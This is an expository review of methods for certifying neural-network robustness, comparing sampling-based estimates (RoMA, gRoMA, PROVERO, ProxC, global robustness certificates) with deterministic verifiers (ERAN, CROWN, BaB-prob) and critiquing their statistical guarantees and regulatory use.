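The two-pixel picture shows how assuming the wrong distribution shape can distort the estimate. Its pixel sum has a mean of 1.18 and a standard deviation of 0.082, and the label changes when the sum falls to 1. A normal curve puts 1.4% of draws at or below 1, nearly three times the true 0.5%. At a radius of 0.09, where p is 0, the normal curve still gives 0.7%. The fit would be much better for a sum of 784 independent pixel changes, because such sums are close to normal except in the extreme tails, but estimating a very small p depends on those tails.

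### RoMA against exact counts

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into smaller and smaller pieces until each either contains only violations or contains none. Adding up the pieces gives the exact p. It finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks:

| Exact p | RoMA's p | Time, Exact Count | Time, RoMA |
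|---|---|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |

RoMA was never off by more than one percentage point. For the smallest p, the one-point error was 9% in relative terms, in the unsafe direction. None of these networks needed a fitted curve, because counting label changes among 10,000 draws is typically accurate to within half a percentage point.

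Levy and colleagues also tested both methods on five networks of about 300 units from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. RoMA estimated p at between 0.8% and 2.8%, but Exact Count ran out of time on all five networks, so the estimates could not be checked against it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) nevertheless describes the agreement to within 1% as a result for 300-unit ACAS Xu networks.

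The 2025 study then applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both versions had been trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. When Levy and colleagues replaced words with others of similar meaning, the outputs passed the normality test for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, the outputs failed the test even after the Box–Cox transformation.

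They reported results for the typing errors anyway but warned that the formal guarantee no longer applied. From 500 altered versions of each of 500 sentences, they estimated that the two models kept the right label 94.44% and 93.94% of the time. Single-character changes are few enough to try them all, and doing so for all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61% and 93.84%. This agreement gives little support for using the normal curve, which didn't fit. The figures are averages over hundreds of sentences with violation rates around 5% or 6%, and a plain count from the same draws would also estimate them well.

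### From 5% to one in a million

If p is 5%, the threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean of a normal curve. About 50 of 1,000 draws lie beyond it, so the data determine the curve's height there. If p is 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 draws will almost certainly include none beyond it, so the estimate of p comes entirely from the curve's assumed shape.

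RoMA can miss rare but severe errors for the same reason as CC-Cert. Suppose a classifier is confidently wrong for 0.01% of perturbations and its outputs otherwise follow a normal curve. In 90% of runs, 1,000 draws include no confident errors, so the normality test cannot detect them. At a threshold where the curve predicts a probability of 5%, the true value is 5.01%, so the estimate would closely match exact counting. But where the curve predicts 10⁻⁶, the true value is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher.

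Even if the distribution is normal, the predicted probability is uncertain because the tester has to estimate the mean and standard deviation. With 1,000 draws, errors in these two estimates typically change a predicted probability of 10⁻⁶ by a factor of about 1.7. RoMA reports a single estimate for each image, without an uncertainty interval. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) calculates an error for averages over many images, but assumes the estimate for each image is correct.

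Levy and Perl propose using RoMA to certify products for regulators, with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ as their example. They accept that RoMA can't support a formal certificate when the outputs fail the normality test, and suggest narrowing the range of perturbations until they pass. The certificate would then cover a range chosen to suit the method, even though typing errors and dirty lenses occur whether or not the resulting outputs are normally distributed.

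They also write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the required sample size in advance. For an allowance of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, this gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ draws, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. The zero-violation rule requires 4.6 billion draws, which would take a little over an hour at the same speed. It also assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

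## From one input to a whole input distribution

The methods so far estimate p around one chosen image. A certificate for a product, such as Levy and Perl's example of an emergency braking system, has to cover images that nobody has tested.

Certificates at chosen images can't by themselves show that a network is robust over a whole input distribution. A network could be perfectly stable around 100 test photographs and erratic everywhere else. It would then pass at all 100, at any level of confidence, but fail at the next photograph. Mangal and colleagues raised this objection in 2019, and also noted that testers usually choose their images ad hoc.

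The remedy is to draw the images at random from the distribution of inputs that the network will receive. Each image then counts as a coin toss, as each perturbation did before. If 459 randomly drawn images all pass a test, the tester can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of inputs would fail it. The implications for safety depend on the test.

### Three global claims

Let D be the distribution of inputs, and let p(x) be the violation probability around the input x. Three different claims about D all go by the name of global robustness:

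- The average claim is that p is small on average: E[p(x)] ≤ θ.
- The per-input claim is that most inputs have a small p: P(p(x) > θ) ≤ β.
- The worst-case claim is that most inputs have no adversarial example within the radius: P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε changes the label) ≤ β.

In each formula x is a random draw from D, and β is the share of inputs that may be exceptions. (ProbAcc measures the per-input claim on a test set.)

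The two-pixel classifier shows how the claims come apart. Take uniform noise with a radius of 0.1, and set θ to 1% and β to 5%. Here are three possible populations of pictures:

| Pictures | Average p | Share with p ≤ 1% | Share without an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a pixel sum of 1.18 | 0.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 97% have a sum of 1.3, 3% a sum of 1.01 | 1.4% | 97% | 97% |
| 90% have a sum of 1.3, 10% a sum of 1.14 | 0.45% | 90% | 90% |

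When every picture has a sum of 1.18, the average and per-input claims hold, but an attacker can change every label. When 3% of pictures are almost on the boundary, only the average claim fails. When 10% of pictures are moderately close to the boundary, only the average claim holds.

The worst-case claim implies the per-input claim, because an input without an adversarial example has a p of 0. The per-input claim implies that the average p is at most θ + β, because even the exceptions have a p of at most 1. In the other direction, if the average p is a, then by Markov's inequality at most a share a/t of inputs have a p of t or more. For example, if the average is 0.01%, at most 1% of inputs have a p of 1% or more. Neither of the claims about noise implies the worst-case claim, as the pictures with a sum of 1.18 show.

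### Random pairs of nearby inputs

The definition that Mangal and colleagues proposed is different from all three. Draw two inputs, x and x′, independently from D, and keep the pair only if the two lie within the radius of each other. Let f be the network's full list of output scores. The network is probabilistically robust if

P(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − θ

The constant k limits how fast the scores may change, and a function that respects such a limit everywhere is called Lipschitz. This definition is attractive because it compares pairs of inputs that really occur, so it doesn't require choosing a noise distribution.

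One of its three drawbacks is that close pairs are very hard to find, because two randomly drawn photographs almost never differ by as little as pixel noise.

The definition also gives crowded regions more weight. Suppose half of the inputs are spread over a hundred times the volume of the other half. About 99% of close pairs then come from the crowded half, so a network could fail on every close pair in the sparse half and still satisfy the definition with θ = 1%.

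Finally, slowly changing scores don't guarantee a stable label. The two-pixel classifier satisfies the condition for every pair when k is 2 and distances are measured in the ℓ2 norm, yet noise changes the label of the picture (0.50, 0.51) 45% of the time. Li, Zhao and colleagues make the same objection to a related definition in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

To check the property, Mangal and colleagues combine a proof technique with sampling:

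1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to the combined network.
2. Work backwards from the violation condition with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that calculates with whole sets of values at once. This gives a collection of polyhedra (regions with flat sides) that together contain every violating pair. They are an over-approximation, because they usually contain harmless pairs as well.
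3. Draw pairs inside each polyhedron, discard those that are too far apart, and check the rest for violations. Weight the results by the size of the polyhedron and the density of D there.
4. Add up the estimates and compare the total with θ.

The proof step ensures that the sampling doesn't miss a region containing violations, and the sampling corrects for the harmless pairs in the polyhedra. Suppose violating pairs have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the polyhedra have a probability of 10⁻⁵. If the tester can draw pairs from D restricted to the polyhedra, one draw in ten is a violation, and 900 draws measure the rate to within 10%. Drawing from D directly would take 100 million draws. The gain vanishes if the polyhedra cover nearly everything, which is a real danger with deep networks because approximation errors grow from layer to layer. The algorithm also needs a formula or program for D, and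 it doesn't bound the error of its answer. The published version also doesn't divide by the probability that a pair is close, although the definition requires it.

*Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, avoids sampling. It represents D by a generative network, which turns random numbers into realistic inputs. For any box of random numbers, the procedure computes the box's exact probability and a proven upper limit on how fast the classifier's scores change over the resulting inputs. The researchers only sketch a search for choosing the boxes. The search succeeds once the proven pairs have a total probability of 1 − θ, which they acknowledge is impossible if the probability of drawing a close pair is lower than that.

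### Averaging over inputs

The average claim is much easier to test, and Mu and Lim argue that it is also the right one. They call the average "tower robustness" after the tower law, by which averaging the group averages gives the overall average. Tower robustness is the probability that the network gives the right label to a random perturbation of a random input. They object to scores like ProbAcc because a tester can raise them by choosing a looser θ, and because scores with different settings aren't comparable.

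Their method nevertheless starts with θ. It runs an exact binomial test on each image, with error budget δ, to decide whether p is at most θ. If a share S of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

(1 − θ)(S − δ) / (1 + δ)

An image that meets the limit keeps its label at least 1 − θ of the time, and the terms in δ allow for wrong verdicts. The plus sign in the denominator is an algebra error and should be a minus. The bound is still valid but looser than necessary. With Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both θ and δ, a network that passes on every image gets a bound of 74% instead of 90%.

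They tested six ways of training a network. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, Robey and colleagues' method gave the highest lower bound, over 90.6%, and training on attacked images came next with just over 80%. The 90.6% must come from stricter settings than the defaults, because the defaults can't give a bound above 74%.

A simpler method is to draw one perturbation for each of 10,000 random images and count the correct labels. If 9,300 are correct, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on tower robustness is about 92.4% at 99% confidence. This requires 10,000 network runs but no choice of θ. It also accounts for chance in the selection of images, which the formula above leaves out even though S is itself an estimate. The longer method has the advantage that an image can count in full if a deterministic verifier has proved it robust.

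gRoMA also estimates an average, one class at a time. The tester draws n images of the class, discards any that the network misclassifies, scores each of the others with RoMA's fitted normal curve, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far this average may be from the true average for the class. Strictly, gRoMA's definition of robustness concerns the network's score for the class, which must change by less than a set amount, and not the label.

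Levy and colleagues applied gRoMA to a network with about 800,000 parameters, using 100 images for each CIFAR-10 class. Average robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. The airplane figure isn't comparable with the others because the airplane images all showed one type of airliner, which the team expected to score well.

Levy and colleagues reported that the chance of an error above five percentage points was below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for several other classes. These figures are too optimistic. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that the values can never exceed, which for robustness scores are 0% and 100%. Levy and colleagues instead used a range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean, assuming that the scores are normally distributed. They are not, because they cluster just below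 the maximum of 100%.

With the correct range and 100 images, there is up to a 61% chance that the sample average overestimates the true average by more than five percentage points. At 99% confidence the margin of error is 15 points, so the ships' average of 99.52% supports a claim of only about 84%. As with CC-Cert, the observed spread does not reveal rare, severe failures that the sample misses.

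### Certificates for regulators

Levy and Perl want to use gRoMA to enforce the law. They point out that rules such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be robust but don't specify an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. Under their April 2026 proposal, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of perturbations. The developer then tests the product, which passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit.

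The proposal has merits, but a plain binomial test shares them all, so they aren't reasons to prefer gRoMA. The authority has to decide openly how much risk is acceptable before anyone sees a result. Anyone with access to the product can repeat the test and refute a false certificate. The test doesn't need the network's weights, so an outside laboratory can run it on a proprietary system and repeat it after every update.

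Levy and Perl divide the braking system's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe this as a proof of concept and report no measurements.

Measurements would be hard to get, because gRoMA applies Hoeffding's inequality to images, so the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ draws it requires at this limit would have to be different photographs of pedestrians. Even the zero-violation rule needs 4.6 billion photographs, each randomly perturbed once, with no failures. At one photograph per second, collecting them would take 146 years. More perturbations of the same photographs can't replace new photographs, because they provide no information about pedestrians who look different.

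The units also don't match, since the limit is per hour and gRoMA's result is per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every misclassified image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

Levy and Perl acknowledge many of the limits. The tools are academic and have no record of industrial use. The authority may choose perturbations that don't match the real hazards. Sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system passes, and Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that a safe one may fail. The certificate doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs, and it lapses if conditions on the road differ materially from those in the test. They regard these as limits on where the framework applies. For a failure limit of 10⁻⁹, however, the required sample size alone makes a certificate infeasible. For a limit of one failure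 in 10,000, the zero-violation rule would need only about 46,000 images.

### Cumulative robustness curves

An average can't show whether failures are spread thinly or concentrated on a few inputs. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the per-input claim for every threshold at once. Their cumulative robustness function is

R(t) = P(p(x) ≤ t)

the share of inputs whose violation probability is at most t. The curve rises with t. At t = 0 it gives the share of inputs that noise never affects, which for ordinary networks is almost the same as the share without adversarial examples.

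Estimating the curve requires sampling both inputs and perturbations of each input, and sampling perturbations takes a lot of computation when p is tiny. The ACE algorithm uses a fast approximation for every input and corrects it with slow splitting runs on a few dozen of them. The approximation draws 200 perturbations of each input, fits a normal distribution to the rival class's lead, and computes a rough p from the fit. A linear regression between the logarithms of the two estimates then corrects the rough values for all the other inputs.

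For D, Li and colleagues used a program that generates handwritten characters stroke by stroke, so they could draw as many realistic inputs as they liked. ACE took just under two hours on 800 characters, 60 of them measured by splitting. It estimated that 95% of characters have a p of at most 10⁻⁵, 86% at most 10⁻¹⁰ and 74% at most 10⁻¹⁵. If these estimates are right, about a quarter of the characters have adversarial examples that random testing would almost never find.

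They present the method within a framework that guarantees a small error with high probability. The guarantee covers error from the choice of characters, but only if each p is correct, and neither splitting nor regression has a bound on the error in p. Splitting alone gave similar percentages, but this is weak confirmation because ACE takes its corrections from splitting. The splitting runs were also short, with 200 images and 10 moves per level, whereas Webb and colleagues needed at least 250 moves for acceptable accuracy on handwritten digits.

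### Adversarial examples across the distribution

The worst-case claim requires a different test for each input. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs at random and pass each one to a "robustness oracle", a program that returns the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They also record the network's confidence in its label (the highest softmax output). Each input becomes a point with two coordinates, distance and confidence.

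An input is a counterexample for a radius r and a confidence level c if its confidence is at least c but its distance is below r. On the plane of distances and confidences, the counterexamples for each choice of r and c fill a region with one corner. Blohm and colleagues want a sample that hits every such region whose probability is at least β. Statisticians call this an ε-net (the ε in the name is a probability, written β here because ε is the radius). A random sample of size s is one with probability at least 1 − δ/2 if

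s ≥ (2 / (β ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − exp(−sβ/8)))

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the regions, a measure of how many ways they can divide a set of points. It depends only on the shape of the regions in the plane, so the number of pixels, the number of classes and the size of the network don't appear in the formula.

For β = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, the sample size is 989,534. The zero-violation rule would require about 53,000 inputs for a single r and c fixed in advance, so covering every r and c at once takes about 19 times as many.

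The theorem also needs enough confident inputs. Let c_max be a confidence level that, judging by the same sample, at least a share p_min of all inputs exceed. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every r and every c up to c_max. If the sample contains no counterexample for r and c,

P(distance(x) < r given confidence(x) ≥ c) < β / p_min

This is because the fraction of all inputs that are both confident and fragile is below β, while the fraction that are confident is at least p_min. With p_min = 0.01, fewer than 1% of the confident inputs have an adversarial example closer than r. In practice, the tester sets r to the smallest distance among the sampled inputs whose confidence is at least c. A new input then gets a radius that depends on its confidence.

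The guarantee holds only if the oracle never overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Exact verifiers meet this condition but are slow. LiRPA, a faster verifier, also meets it, because it returns a distance within which it has proved that no adversarial example exists. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most favours a wrong label, can overstate the distance because the adversarial example it finds may not be the closest. With PGD as the oracle, the theorem therefore limits how often this attack succeeds, not how often adversarial examples exist.

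The experiments used the PGD oracle for the largest network, which had 9.5 million parameters. They used LiRPA for networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, and processing 31,635 samples for a network of that size took about four hours. Those runs used larger values of β and p_min, which raised the limit from 1% to 5%.

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 experiments on 40 networks and compared each result with 10,000 test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 experiments. The other 19 are 8% of the total, which is more than the δ of 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of the excess to unrepresentative images in particular data splits. Because they did not have a million fresh images, they made their samples by adding Gaussian noise to about 10,000 held-out ones. The theorem therefore applies to noisy copies of those images, and the results on real test images are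 empirical evidence that the guarantee carries over to them reasonably well.

### Approving inputs one by one

A system in use may need a decision about each input as it arrives. Randomized smoothing can certify that no perturbation within a radius changes the smoothed classifier's label, but it takes about 2,000 network runs per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces this certificate with a test called ProxC, which runs the network on one noisy copy of the input and approves the input if the predicted class's score is above a cut-off.

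To set the cut-off, the tester runs the expensive certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Let n be their number, and let m be how many the cheap test approves although the expensive one couldn't certify them. For Gaussian noise with spread σ, the tester takes the lowest cut-off for which

(1 + m) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is that, whatever an attacker does within an ℓ2 radius of ε, the probability that the next input is both approved and given a changed label is at most α.

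On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, α = 5% and σ = 0.5, smoothing certified 70% of images and ProxC approved 56%. Approval takes one network run, and choosing the label takes another 50. The measured false approval rate was 2.3%.

Larger radii quickly require too many images. At a radius of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.41%, so even a perfect record requires at least about 245 images. At 0.75, it requires about 1,200, which probably explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no ProxC result there.

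The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the test approves only 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrong. The guarantee is "marginal", meaning it averages over inputs, the choice of calibration images and the noise, so it doesn't hold for each class separately. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes are equally common, the test could fail on every image in 50 of them and still stay within the limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ProxC for uses that tolerate occasional errors, such as auditing large datasets.

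### When the inputs change

All these guarantees concern the distribution that supplied the sample. Suppose that a developer tests a traffic-sign classifier on daytime photographs, and that it is perfectly robust on them. After release, 20% of the photographs come from night driving. At night, random noise changes the label 10% of the time, every photograph has an adversarial example, and the scores of similar photographs differ sharply. The network is as confident as by day. If day and night photographs are equally densely spread and never close to each other, the guarantees change as follows:

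| Quantity | Daytime test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Average p (tower robustness, gRoMA) | 0% | 2% |
| Inputs with p above 1% (cumulative curve) | 0% | 20% |
| Inputs with an adversarial example (Blohm and colleagues) | 0% | 20% |
| Close pairs whose scores differ too much (Mangal and colleagues) | 0% | 5.9% |
| Inputs approved despite a changed label (ProxC) | 0% | up to 20% |

Every certificate with a limit of 1% is now false, and so is ProxC's 5%. More daytime samples would not have helped.

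If the change is small and the tester knows its size, part of a guarantee may survive. The usual measure is the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The average p can rise by at most Λ. Blohm and colleagues prove that their limit of β/p_min becomes

(β + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

With β = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, a Λ of 0.1% raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.5% raises it above 100%, where it rules nothing out. The paper's noisy samples are probably much further than 0.5% from clean photographs, since noise is easy to detect.

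The stricter a certificate's limit on the failure rate, the more easily new kinds of input can invalidate it. Suppose a network has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which is also the certified limit. If one input in a million is then of a new kind on which the network always fails, the failure rate rises to about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the limit. An operator would need to watch 4.6 million inputs to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the new kind.

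Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that moves the vehicle to a safe state when conditions leave the certified range, and Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest resetting the cut-off with a few recent images. Both help with changes large enough to notice. A change in conditions does not affect a certificate for a single image, because the image, the network and the perturbation distribution stay the same. A system with enough time could therefore test each input on arrival, using several hundred or more network runs per input.

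## Comparison with deterministic certification

Sampling can bound how common label changes are, but it can't rule them out. A deterministic verifier is designed to rule them out within a given radius of one input. It uses the network's weights to compute the smallest lead the original class can have over each rival within that radius. If all these leads are positive, no adversarial example exists within the radius. The verifier uses no random draws, so its result needs no allowed error probability δ and doesn't depend on a perturbation distribution.

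Deterministic certification supports a stronger claim than any sampling test can, but the verifier needs the network's weights, and its running time can grow very quickly with network size.

### Searching on/off patterns

Most verifiers handle networks made of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function of the pixels. Linear programming can then quickly find the lowest lead among the inputs that produce this on/off pattern. An exact verifier could repeat the calculation for every pattern and take the lowest result. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to rule out nearly all of them in large groups.

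A verifier is sound if it calls a network robust only when the network really is robust. It is complete if it proves robustness whenever robustness holds. As Baluta and colleagues explain, a "No" from a complete verifier means that an adversarial example exists, while a "No" from an incomplete one settles nothing. (They also call PROVERO sound, but there the word means that a verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, give or take the margin η.)

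For ReLU networks, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is also in NP, because a single linear program can confirm that an adversarial example exists, given the on/off pattern it produces in the ReLUs. So unless P equals NP, no exact verifier can run in time polynomial in network size in every case. This worst-case result doesn't establish how quickly the running time must grow, and verifiers may still be fast on many real networks.

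### A two-neuron example

Fast verifiers compute bounds on the lead without examining every pattern, and these bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. Take a classifier with two pixels and two ReLU units. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels, as fractions of the radius, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The original class's lead is

lead = 2.5 − ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

The lead never falls below 0.5, so the classifier is robust. The simplest way to try to prove this is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting both maxima gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5 for the lead. This bound is negative, so it does not prove that the classifier is robust. It is too low because it subtracts 2 for both units at once, although the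 first outputs 2 only when b is 1 and the second only when b is −1.

Linear bound propagation retains some of this information. If a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit's output never exceeds the straight line

u(z − l) / (u − l)

which joins the two ends of its graph. Here the line is z/2 + 1 for both units. Adding the two lines cancels b and shows that the outputs sum to at most a + 2. The lead is therefore at least 0.5 − a, which is never below −0.5. This is closer to the truth, but still not a proof.

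Branching completes it. The verifier splits the problem according to whether each unit is on or off:

| First unit | Second unit | Lead | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2.5 − 2a | 0.5 |
| On | Off | 2.5 − a − b | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 2.5 − a + b | 0.5 |
| Off | Off | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lead is positive in every case, so no adversarial example exists. Verifiers that use branch and bound compute a quick bound first and split a unit only if the bound is inconclusive. They are complete if they are allowed to split every unit, but each split can double the number of cases.

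The bounds get looser from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with two layers of two units. The network's true output range is −33 to about 18.9. Interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, and CROWN, a widely used form of linear bound propagation, gives −42 to 24.3.

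### PROVERO against ERAN

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, which they considered the most scalable deterministic verifier at the time. They used 33 MNIST networks, with up to 88,500 units, and eleven ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.25. At radii above 0.05, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images. PROVERO finished within its ten-minute limit on every case that ERAN did not resolve, and returned "Yes" or "No" in over 95% of them. Wherever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also returned "Yes".

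With the settings in this comparison, PROVERO's "Yes" shows only that p is at most 0.11%, so the 95% doesn't mean that it succeeded at ERAN's task. Many of the open cases probably had adversarial examples, especially at a radius of 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from black to white. ERAN can't prove robustness in such cases because the classifier isn't robust there, and it can't report a violation either because its analysis is incomplete. An attack that found an adversarial example would have settled such a case.

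The agreement is also to be expected, because if no adversarial example exists, p is 0 and PROVERO must return "Yes" at least 99% of the time. Agreement therefore tests whether both programs work as intended, but not whether a "Yes" from PROVERO predicts that robustness can be proved.

PROVERO's advantage over ERAN is clearer in scale than in precision. Baluta and colleagues ran only DeepZono, the fastest of ERAN's four analyses, and ERAN might have decided more cases with the others. DeepPoly ran out of memory on their machine, and they left out the two slower, more precise analyses. On the five largest networks they tested, all trained on ImageNet, ERAN timed out every time, while PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image.

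### Bounds from both sides

Sampling can also be combined with proof. Webb and colleagues studied a small convolutional network for MNIST as it was trained with Wong and Kolter's method, which makes a network easier to certify. The method encloses all the outputs that the perturbations could produce in a larger convex region. If the original class scores highest throughout that region, this proves that the image is robust. Some robust images cannot be certified this way, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on the share that are robust.

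Webb and colleagues ran their splitting method on 50 test images and counted those with an estimated p of zero. The share of such images is an upper bound on the share that are robust, because splitting always gives a robust image an estimate of zero but also gives zero to some images with rare violations. The bound holds even if splitting misses an isolated region of violations, because a miss can only raise the count. The true share for the 50 images lies between this bound and the lower bound from certification.

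Wong and Kolter's method ran out of GPU memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 until the 32nd round of robust training. Splitting stayed within memory and gave an upper bound on the share of robust images in every case. But an upper bound alone can't show that any image is robust, and the share of images on which a strong attack fails is also an upper bound.

### Progress since then

These comparisons date from 2018 to 2020. Verifiers have improved since, and they now compete every year on standard problems. Eight teams took part in the sixth competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to finalise their settings before the organisers published the test problems. The seventh competition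 was announced for July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

Marzari and colleagues' tests of α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching and runs on graphics cards, give an idea of the scale that deterministic certification can currently handle. The test problems came from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. On a CIFAR-10 network with 45,000 units, α,β-CROWN decided 70 of 72 problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem. The perturbations in these problems vary only 16 parameters, which control a smooth change in brightness across the picture. On a TinyImageNet network with 17 convolutional layers, it decided 18 of 24 problems, with a limit of 200 seconds per problem.

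Deterministic verifiers can now give definite answers on moderately large image networks, but these networks are still far smaller than the ImageNet networks on which PROVERO ran in 2020. Competition problems may also use very small radii. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, had to double the radii in one set of CIFAR-100 problems from the 2025 competition to make a test of probabilistic robustness challenging.

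### Bounding p from the weights

The same bounds can limit p instead of ruling out every violation. PROVEN, the 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, starts from a linear lower bound on the lead. The label can change only where this bound is zero or negative, so the probability that the bound is zero or negative is an upper bound on p. Estimating this probability doesn't require running the network, because the bound is a weighted sum of pixel changes. With many pixels, PROVEN uses concentration inequalities, which limit the probability that such a sum falls far from its average.

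PROVEN's bound on p can be loose. If the constant in the two-neuron example is 1.9 instead of 2.5, some perturbations change the label. The linear bound on the lead becomes −0.1 − a, which is zero or negative whenever a is at least −0.1. If a and b are independent and uniform, this happens 55% of the time, so PROVEN's approach gives an upper bound of 55% on p, while the true value is 2.56%.

In Marzari and colleagues' comparison of seven real networks, tolerating a violation probability p of up to 1% raised PROVEN's certified radius by only 5% to 60% over CROWN's worst-case proof. A 1% tolerance should often allow a much larger increase, because random noise mostly cancels in high dimensions. PROVEN gains less because its linear bounds must hold for every perturbation within the radius, and they become looser as the radius grows.

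Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas proposed a different relaxation in 2019. They describe each unit by linear and quadratic inequalities and solve the resulting semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices. The method is also sound but incomplete, and it scales much worse. Wang and Tsiotras found that it ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network they tried. On toy networks, it proved none of 49 true statements about p, while PROVEN proved 9.

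### Branching on probabilities

Branch and bound can close the gap between these bounds and the true p. PV, a method published by Boetius, Leue and Sutter in 2024, divides the input space into boxes. A fast verifier then tries to prove that each box contains either no violations or only violations. The total probability of the boxes proven to contain only violations is a lower bound on p, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. PV keeps dividing the undecided boxes until the bounds are close enough. This works well when the input has few dimensions, but images with hundreds of pixels require far too many boxes.

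BaB-prob, Wang and Tsiotras's method, instead splits the problem into cases by whether a unit is on or off. In the two-neuron example, splitting the first unit lowers the upper bound on p from 55% to 20%. Splitting the second as well makes the result exact. The case with both units on contributes 2.44% and the two cases with one unit on contribute 0.06% each, so p is 2.56%. A network has finitely many units, so BaB-prob eventually reaches the exact answer on any ReLU network if the probability of each case can be computed exactly. Wang and Tsiotras prove that it is sound and complete in this sense.

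They tested whether p was at most 5% under Gaussian noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. Here are the shares of problems that each method solved, with the better of BaB-prob's two strategies for choosing which unit to split:

| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob | Average time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 23% | 23% | 100% | 6 s |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
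| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

PROVEN took less than a tenth of a second on all of these. BaB-prob solved the most problems on images, and PV solved the most on the aircraft networks, where dividing five inputs is easier than splitting 300 units. As in Anderson and Sojoudi's experiments, each image test considered only one randomly chosen rival class.

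The method's guarantee is deterministic in theory but statistical in the experiments. Each branch requires the probability that the noise satisfies several linear inequalities at once. This is hard to compute exactly with hundreds of pixels, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random draws. The calculated confidence in the verdict was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. The calculation uses estimated variances, and because the program may continue until the confidence is high enough, it also has the weakness of repeated checks.

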